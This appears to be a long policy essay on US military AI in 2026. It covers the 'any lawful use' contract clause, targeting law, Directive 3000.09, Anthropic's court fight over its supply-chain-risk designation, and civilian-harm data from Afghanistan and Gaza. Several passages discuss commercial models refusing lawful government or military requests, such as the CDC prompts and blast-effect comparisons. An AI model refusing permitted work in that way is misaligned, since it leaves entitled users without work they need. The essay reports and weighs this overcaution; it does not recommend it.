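The case for speed in AI rests on competition. Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race that the side that learns and deploys fastest will win. If China's forces could find and strike targets in minutes while American staff waited months for a software certificate, the delay might lead to far more deaths than an occasional bad answer from a model. Trump made a related point when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, according to SecurityWeek's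 *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. Hegseth's memo asserts that the risk of delay is greater than the risk of misalignment, but does not estimate either risk.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to direct artillery, and found that it matched the efficiency of the best unit in recent American history with 2,000 fewer people. The study came out around 2024, before the current cuts and the January memo. It supports using AI in targeting but does not show that the gains required fewer safeguards.

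The objection to commercial safeguards is that companies train their models mainly for the public, so a refusal that makes sense for an anonymous user may make none for an officer with a lawful task. Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A model might decline to compare the blast effects of two bombs, and so stop a planner from choosing the one less likely to destroy the flats next door. It might decline to translate a threat because the text is violent. In such cases the safeguard gets in the way of precautions, and removing it could reduce harm to civilians. The bias tests examine how often models refuse lawful military requests. The objection does not by itself justify removing every limit, because a supplier could remove the unhelpful refusals and keep those that concern attacks on civilians.

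### Caution from serving officers

Caution about military AI comes from within the armed forces as well as from civilian critics. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI deciding what to hit, but said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

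Bradley's record gives the remark some weight. Bryant told ProPublica that Bradley had strongly supported the civilian-harm team in an earlier command, ordered reviews of past strikes that went wrong and used the findings to require changes. Bradley later defended a second strike that killed survivors of the first on an alleged drug boat, so he is hardly an opponent of the administration's use of force. His condition for AI is also practical, because a commander can have justified confidence in a model only after someone has tested it on similar terrain, targets and data. Hegseth's memo lists such testing among possible blockers.

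Other senior officers have defended the civilian-harm programme. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation in 2025 that commanders saw "positive impacts" from it. Cooper said at a hearing that summer that he wanted its ideas to be "part of our culture", though his command had lost most of the team that worked on them.

Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre, told SecurityWeek that the public often underestimates how cautiously the military approaches new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, and they have their own reasons to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrong targets. This is a fair objection to the idea that officers are eager to hand decisions to a chatbot. It suggests that officers will keep doing some checks even where no rule requires them, if they have the time and staff.

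Special operations leaders mostly describe modest uses for AI, such as paperwork and other routine tasks, but even these can affect a strike. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the air force's special operations command, told Congress in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators. This may get a warning about civilians to the operators in time for them to act on it, but the bot may also drop the warning when it shortens the text, and the operators could not tell unless somebody compared it with the original.

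## Legal analysis: what "any lawful use" still forbids

Hegseth's January memo requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Its defenders correctly tell critics that unlawful strikes remain illegal. How much protection the law provides depends on what it requires of people who use a machine's recommendations, and on who can enforce those requirements.

In the earlier example of a clinic listed as an ammunition depot, removing every limit except the law would mean that the ROE no longer require a second means of identification, a junior officer can approve the strike, and the AI supplier has no say. The officer still may not attack a building known to be a clinic, must presume a building is civilian in cases of doubt, and must make all feasible checks. But the legality of the officer's decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time. If the file looked sound and the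 officer checked it as a reasonable commander would, the strike may have been lawful even though it killed patients.

IHL therefore forbids malice and carelessness, but not honest error. A force that drops the stricter rules its government had added can kill more civilians without breaking the law more often. A generative model that writes persuasive but wrong files would add to these honest errors.

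### Verification at a thousand targets a day

Most of the legal argument about AI-assisted targeting concerns the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, describes how the time available for verification has shrunk. The paper reports that the United States credits its decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

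If verifying each target takes one person an hour, verifying 1,000 targets a day requires 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one person could go through all 1,000 in under six hours, but could do little more than confirm that each file was complete.

Article 57 sets no minimum time for checking a target. A lawyer would have to ask whether more time was feasible, which depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, and the American definition of "feasible" takes such military factors into account. A building that has stood for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow. If a command chose to strike hundreds of such buildings a day, lack of time would be a weak excuse for not checking them, because the command set the pace.

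AI can also make the legal duty stricter. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the standard for judging an attack may rise when technology makes additional precautions feasible. If software can compare a target with recent imagery and a public map of clinics in a few seconds, a commander who skips the comparison is harder to excuse than one who would have needed an analyst to spend a day on it. By this reasoning, the tools that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre built for Maven may have raised the standard that American commanders must meet, though the higher standard protects people only if somebody later examines whether the commander met it.

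### Weapons reviews, and software that is not a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal check much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

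Decision-support software is hard to classify under this rule. A reviewer who looks only for weapons will pass over a program that ranks buildings, but the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader. A method is a way of conducting hostilities, and a force that picks most of its targets from a machine's list has arguably adopted a new one. The opposing argument is that staff have always used maps, databases and spreadsheets to choose targets, and these are not sent for weapons review. A sensible test might be how much the decision depends on the software's output. Review would then cover software that produces a conclusion, but not software that only stores an analyst's.

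Even a state that accepted the broader reading might get little from the review. Article 36 reviews work best on things with stable properties, such as a shell that always scatters fragments over the same area. Few reviewers would find a language model unlawful in all circumstances, since it can summarise weather reports as well as target files. A useful review would set conditions on which sources the model may use, how many files a person may review in an hour, and which kinds of target need a second look. The reviewer would have to repeat this work for each new version, and Hegseth wants new versions in use within 30 days of public release.

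Shoker and Dorsey would test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work, since a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly in a hurried targeting cell. They say that companies mostly set their own safety standards, and that the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. If so, neither the supplier nor the law guarantees that anyone has tested a model for this use before it drafts a target file.

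### Who answers for a wrong strike

A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This is legally correct, since software cannot commit a war crime or stand trial for one.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, found in article 86 of the Protocol and a similar rule in customary law, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's violation if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A general who learns that a targeting cell approves every file in 20 seconds, and lets it carry on, might be responsible if the cell's carelessness amounts to a crime.

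That condition is hard to meet. The gravest war crimes require wilful conduct, and an officer who attacked a clinic because he believed a wrong file did not attack it wilfully. Commanders must prevent crimes by their subordinates, but the model is not a subordinate. The engineer who left an outdated record in the database may never have heard of the strike. Patients can therefore be killed even though each person involved behaved tolerably well. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation if it broke the law, but its responsibility does not make any individual criminally liable.

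Command responsibility also depends on information reaching the commander. If nobody investigates the strikes that went wrong, the commander has less reason to suspect the tool and faces less legal risk for continuing to use it. The cuts to civilian-protection staff may therefore weaken accountability even though the rule itself has not changed.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

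The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might choose an area, an hour and a type of target, then launch a drone that searches for tanks and attacks those it finds. The commander has exercised judgement, and whether the level of judgement was "appropriate" depends on the terrain, the weapon and how likely the drone is to encounter something else that looks like a tank. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading if it means that someone confirms every target, because the directive exists to govern autonomous weapons.

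The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must test whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. The directive exempts some systems from the senior review, including certain defences against incoming missiles and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

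Recommendation software mostly falls outside these requirements because a person selects the target, at least formally. A drone that recognises military lorries and attacks them by itself would face both senior reviews. The same recognition software would face neither if it suggested lorries for an officer to approve, even if the officer approved one every few seconds and the software made the same mistakes. NOTUS reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI in general or set specific testing protocols for it.

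Even the category of weapons the directive does cover is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

On 5 June 2026, Section 3 of President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

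Annual review is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, and a revision could extend testing to recommendation software as easily as it could drop a senior review. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a senior review would be dropped and wrote to Hegseth asking what considerations were going into the update. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology.

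The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so a weapon that skipped a senior review might breach it and still be lawful. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policies, so a supplier that relies on the word "lawful" in "any lawful use" to keep its model out of an untested weapon is relying partly on rules that the customer controls.

### How Anthropic refused the clause

The dispute over "any lawful use" became public through Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The facts both sides accept appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

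American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

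In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

On surveillance, Anthropic thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". On autonomous warfare, it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The first reason is an objection to the state of the law, on which a company has no special authority, while the second is a manufacturer's warning about its own product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

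Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and obtain Claude without the restrictions. The judge later held it against him that he had threatened to treat Anthropic as both a danger and an indispensable supplier.

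Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth's formal determination on 3 March rested largely on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post about the later appeal on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that Michael cited the refusal itself, the company's ability to alter the model, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding.

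The court record also provides useful evidence on the second step in the critics' argument, that models with fewer safeguards behave worse. According to the record, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training, monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Deleting the two restrictions would therefore have changed what the Pentagon had promised not to do with Claude's answers, without changing any of those answers.

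In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the general commercial model of Claude, found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This supports the complaint that safeguards built for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. It also shows that a supplier can adjust safeguards for a particular customer without giving up every limit on use.

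### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against having courts manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard arguments on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) followed live for Lawfare. The two courts then reached opposite results within a month.

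| Issue | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld, two judges to one |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the Pentagon punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refused contract term |
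| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, the urgency allowed one afterwards |

The conflict comes partly from the statutes. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". His court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied. The government had similarly argued to the appeals court in early September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

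The same First Amendment applies in both courts, so the statutes do not explain their disagreement about speech. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, because they kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential.

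The judges also considered different stages of a model's development and use. Lin stressed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system, and so cannot sabotage it there. Katsas considered the next version, whose behaviour Anthropic would shape through training, and wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, and a military that wants current models has to trust the people who train them, with or without a usage policy.

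Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

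The Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law stands after the September ruling. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin's order still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

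A rehearing may come too late to affect which models the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its vendors. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a promise to obey the law protects civilians adequately.

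### What the other suppliers agreed to

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on the June memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet does not list the companies or the terms. Exceptions like Anthropic's would conflict with the "any lawful use" text that the January memo made standard.

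A company that accepts that text without exceptions could still deliver a model that warns about old records or declines to help attack a hospital. But the company could not object to a lawful use because it thinks the model will perform badly, such as choosing targets for a drone over a crowded town.

Trump's June memorandum puts more pressure on suppliers. According to the White House, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The concern is fair, since commanders need to know that a supplier will not switch off a model during an operation. But "modify" could also include repairs. In that case, a supplier that found its model treating old database entries as new observations would need approval before correcting a version already in use, and forces might keep using the faulty version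 in the meantime.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, says the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use of their products. The wording quoted in the copy on Mondaq is narrower. It covers companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, and only to the extent the law permits. A single refusal during negotiations might not qualify, but few suppliers will want to risk it after Anthropic lost what it says are billions of dollars in business.

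### Who should set the limits

The government's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither soldiers nor voters chose Anthropic's board. The White House describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. Amodei accepted much of this and wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". With eight or more suppliers, private limits could also leave an officer working under several, possibly contradictory, sets of rules.

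The other part concerns reliability in combat. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A planner who loses a tool mid-mission may fall back on an older, worse method, which can endanger civilians as well as troops. This argument is strong against hidden or unpredictable refusals but weaker against a written limit the customer has read in advance, particularly one the supplier cannot enforce remotely.

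Critics of the clause need not believe that companies make good lawmakers. Shoker and Dorsey are as sceptical of the suppliers as of the Pentagon, and argue that corporate "red lines" set a low bar because they concentrate on fully autonomous weapons while the same companies help to build the decision-support tools already in use. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions, for example, would have prevented an officer from using Claude to draft the file on the clinic. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline.

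They object that "lawful" in the clause means little when the user interprets the law in secret. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, the ROE are secret, and the people who might disagree rarely learn what the machine recommended. Outsiders can at least argue in public about the statutes on domestic surveillance, whereas a family in Iran has no comparable way to question a target file. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties organisations, argued about those statutes in a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect.

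The family also cannot easily go to court. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the factory had no connection to terrorism. The judges did not decide whether that was true, because they held that the decision to attack was a political question, unsuitable for courts. The law gives a supplier far better access to a judge than it gives people harmed by an attack. Anthropic, an American company complaining of lost contracts, obtained rulings from two courts within seven months.

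Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could also rely only on its contract.

Lawyers can say which strikes the rules forbid, but secrecy also prevents them from saying how often forces carry out such strikes. Shoker and Dorsey cite Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. Investigators cannot derive the number of violations from that figure. They would need to examine a fair sample of strikes and find out what each commander knew at the time.

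### Repairs in Congress and at the UN

The most detailed repair is in the Senate's version of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and its Republican majority accepted AI provisions that largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association lists the main requirements:

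- Covered systems must allow human supervision and intervention, and must comply with the law of armed conflict and the ROE.
- They must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- The Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons would become law, with criteria for testing.
- A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

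The records and the repository may matter most for the argument about AI errors. If a strike hits a clinic, an investigator could use them to see which database entry the model used and whether other files rely on it. If the reviews were written into statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. Violating the review requirements would then break the law and not just policy, so "any lawful use" would exclude more than it does now.

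The draft still has weak points. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reports that it does not spell out what that judgment would look like when planners use AI for an attack. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill is hardly an attempt to stop it. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, before the directive's September deadline. Both chambers would have to pass the same text for it to become law. Horowitz, who is relaxed about the directive, thinks legislation on the human role in decisions to use force is a place "where Congress could make a difference".

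Other proposals would stop the use of AI until its users had shown that it is safe. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked states to adopt moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. Shoker and Dorsey apply similar reasoning to decision support, and want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. Taken literally, this would suspend AI-based targeting wherever states lack that proof. A general might object that no army has ever had to prove the accuracy of its human analysts in this way, but armies can test people and machines on the same cases. A general might also object that a pause by one side leaves its enemy free to continue, which is why advocates of limits want a treaty.

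States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would also not cover the strike on the clinic, because an officer approved it.

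## The historical record: civilian harm when rules of engagement changed

The American rules for the 2026 campaign against Iran are secret, so the best evidence on whether looser rules increase civilian harm comes from earlier wars in which outsiders learned how the rules had changed. American commanders in Afghanistan tightened their rules in 2009 and loosened them in 2017, and the same UN mission counted civilian deaths throughout. Israel loosened its rules for Gaza within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and soon relied heavily on software to find targets.

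Looser rules can raise the civilian death toll by allowing more strikes or by making each strike deadlier, for instance when pilots are allowed to bomb occupied houses. A force that drops five times as many bombs with the same care will kill roughly five times as many civilians, so the number of strikes is as important as the number of deaths when judging the effect of a rule change.

### Afghanistan: tighter in 2009, looser in 2017

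In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new American commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive and made parts of it public. He told leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be, and allowed strikes on residential compounds only under narrow conditions. Troops under fire from a farmhouse now had to consider withdrawing before requesting an air strike, though they could still call one in to save their own lives if they had no other option.

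The reasons were partly military. US officials feared that civilian casualties would make Afghans less willing to cooperate with them (Shaver and Shapiro 2017).

The UN Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) published annual counts of civilian deaths from air strikes, and the US air force published the number of weapons aircraft released. The table combines the two, with weapons rounded to the nearest hundred. The death counts for 2008 to 2010 cover all forces on the government's side, but the Afghan air force did little bombing then. Later death counts cover international forces only.

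| Year | Civilian deaths from air strikes | Weapons released | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 5,100 | 11 |
| 2009 | 359 | 4,200 | 9 |
| 2010 | 171 | 5,100 | 3 |
| 2016 | 127 | 1,300 | 10 |
| 2017 | 154 | 4,400 | 4 |
| 2018 | 393 | 7,400 | 5 |
| 2019 | 546 | 7,400 | 7 |

Aircraft released about as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008 but killed 69 per cent fewer civilians. This is good evidence that the restrictions worked, because deaths fell while the war was growing. McChrystal's directive was not the only cause, since his predecessor had already issued milder restrictions in 2008. The allies were also bringing in more surveillance drones, which help crews see a family in a compound whatever the rules are.

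In 2017 Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, dropped a requirement that Taliban fighters be close to Afghan or American troops before aircraft could attack them. He told lawmakers that the restrictions that "did not allow us to employ the air power fully" were gone, as quoted in Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose*. Civilian deaths from international air strikes then rose from 154 in 2017 to 546 in 2019. Neta Crawford, a political scientist at Boston University, put the increase from 2016 at 330 per cent in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes* (2020), a study for the Costs of War project.

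The number of weapons rose even faster than civilian deaths between 2016 and 2019, so with Crawford's 2016 baseline, the extra bombing can account for the whole increase in deaths. But measured from 2017, deaths per weapon doubled. The baseline matters this much partly because one battle accounted for a quarter of the 2016 total. Aircraft supporting troops under fire near Kunduz that November killed about 33 civilians.

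The new rule caused part of the extra bombing by opening up targets far from any friendly troops, so critics can fairly count the resulting deaths against it. But the United States also sent more troops and aircraft, and Mother Jones describes a strategy of accepting more bloodshed to put pressure on Taliban negotiators. A government with that strategy would have bombed more under almost any rules that allowed it to, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase was due to the rule.

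The totals also depend on who does the counting. For 2019, the Pentagon acknowledged killing about 108 civilians in Afghanistan, a fifth of UNAMA's figure. UNAMA relied heavily on witnesses and local officials, while the Pentagon gave more weight to its own records and video. They also disagreed about who was a civilian. After American aircraft bombed drug laboratories in western Afghanistan in May 2019, UNAMA verified at least 30 deaths and counted the workers as civilians. American commanders replied that the Taliban ran the laboratories and that the dead were fighters. The American view that "war-sustaining" objects are lawful targets therefore affects the casualty statistics as well as the choice of targets. UNAMA's trend is more reliable than either total, because UNAMA applied much the same method each year.

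### Whether strict rules cost soldiers' lives

Hegseth's main complaint about restrictive rules is that they endanger troops. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, just as the restrictions took hold. But the number of American troops also roughly tripled, to about 100,000, so deaths per soldier changed much less. Many of the new arrivals also went to Taliban strongholds in the south.

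The complaint is stronger when applied to individual battles. On 8 September 2009 insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan soldiers in the Ganjgal valley, near the border with Pakistan. Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter who was with them, wrote that commanders refused repeated calls for artillery and cited the new rules on civilian casualties. Five Americans died. Army investigators blamed poor leadership at the battalion headquarters, and McChrystal's directive did allow fire to rescue troops in danger. But officers who expect to be blamed for a civilian's death may read such an exception too narrowly. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the main restrictions but barred subordinates from adding their own without his approval.

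Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, concluded that the force had reduced them without apparently putting its own troops in more danger. He relied on overall figures, which could miss a real increase in danger for particular platoons.

Restraint may also protect soldiers later, if bombing civilians drives people to join or shelter the insurgents. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested this by comparing Afghan districts with similar earlier trends in violence, some where international forces had harmed civilians and some where they had not. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The paper found no such increase in districts farther away, so local anger explains the violence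 better than propaganda does. It found no similar effect in Iraq.

In Iraq, Condra and Shapiro showed in 2012 that insurgent violence rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, as Shaver and Shapiro recount. Shaver and Shapiro then studied one possible reason, using declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. They found that Iraqis supplied less information after the Coalition killed civilians and more after insurgents did. In Afghanistan, Wright, Condra and colleagues likewise found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that civilians responded to insurgent abuses by giving intelligence to the security forces. Calling off a strike that would kill civilians may therefore save soldiers' lives weeks later, if residents remain willing to warn them about roadside bombs.

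The evidence is mixed. Jason Lyall studied Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya, much of which followed no clear pattern, and reported in 2009 that insurgent attacks from shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to similar villages that were not shelled. In later work on Afghanistan, Lyall found that Taliban attacks increased after air strikes whether or not the strikes had killed civilians. If that is right, a commander who wants to protect troops should worry about the number of strikes as well as their accuracy.

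None of these researchers tested a rule of engagement directly. They measured what happened after civilians died, which a rule can affect only by preventing those deaths. Still, six more violent incidents are too many to leave out of an argument about protecting soldiers. Refusing an air strike immediately endangers people the commander knows, while the benefit may go to another unit the following month. This helps explain why troops in combat resent rules that might make the whole force safer.

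### Gaza: the order of 7 October 2023

Much more is known about how Israel changed its rules than about any American change since 2025. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters confirmed the wording of the orders with officers familiar with the orders.

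| Date | What commanders allowed |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10.50 p.m. | Strikes may endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
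| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking fighters who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten in nearly all strikes, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Israeli officials described the daily figure of 500 as a cap. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might take it for a quota.

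Israeli commanders believed the country's existence was at stake. Hamas-led fighters had just killed up to 1,200 people and taken about 250 hostages, and commanders feared Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon. According to Ynetnews, a senior officer said they needed thousands of strikes quickly and so had to let lower-ranking officers approve them. The military confirmed that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law throughout. It also pointed to Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians, which would raise the civilian toll under any rules.

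General Peter Gersten, an American deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Low-level commanders, he said, could typically approve only strikes expected to kill none. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, quotes him in its account of how far Israel had departed from such limits.

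The orders also made warnings optional. Before the war, the air force often dropped a small projectile on a roof to tell people to leave. It did this in August 2014 at the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after officers had telephoned two neighbours. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the air force attacked him again, with no warning and a one-ton bomb, and killed him and 20 members of his family. Kingsley describes both strikes, which allow an unusually close comparison of the old rules and the new. The military also gained from the change, since the 2014 warning had let its target escape.

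Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as in any comparable period since it began counting about a decade earlier. One of them, on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October, killed 126 to 143 civilians, 68 of them children, and 12 to 24 fighters, according to the records that accompany Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

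The number of strikes rose as well. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war (Ben Daniel, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, 2026). That is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 in 2014. The bombs were also heavy, with 90 per cent of the munitions in the first two weeks weighing 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. Part of the rise in deaths therefore came from the volume of bombing in one of the most crowded places in the world. The war in rural Afghanistan is a poor guide to how many people each bomb would kill in Gaza.

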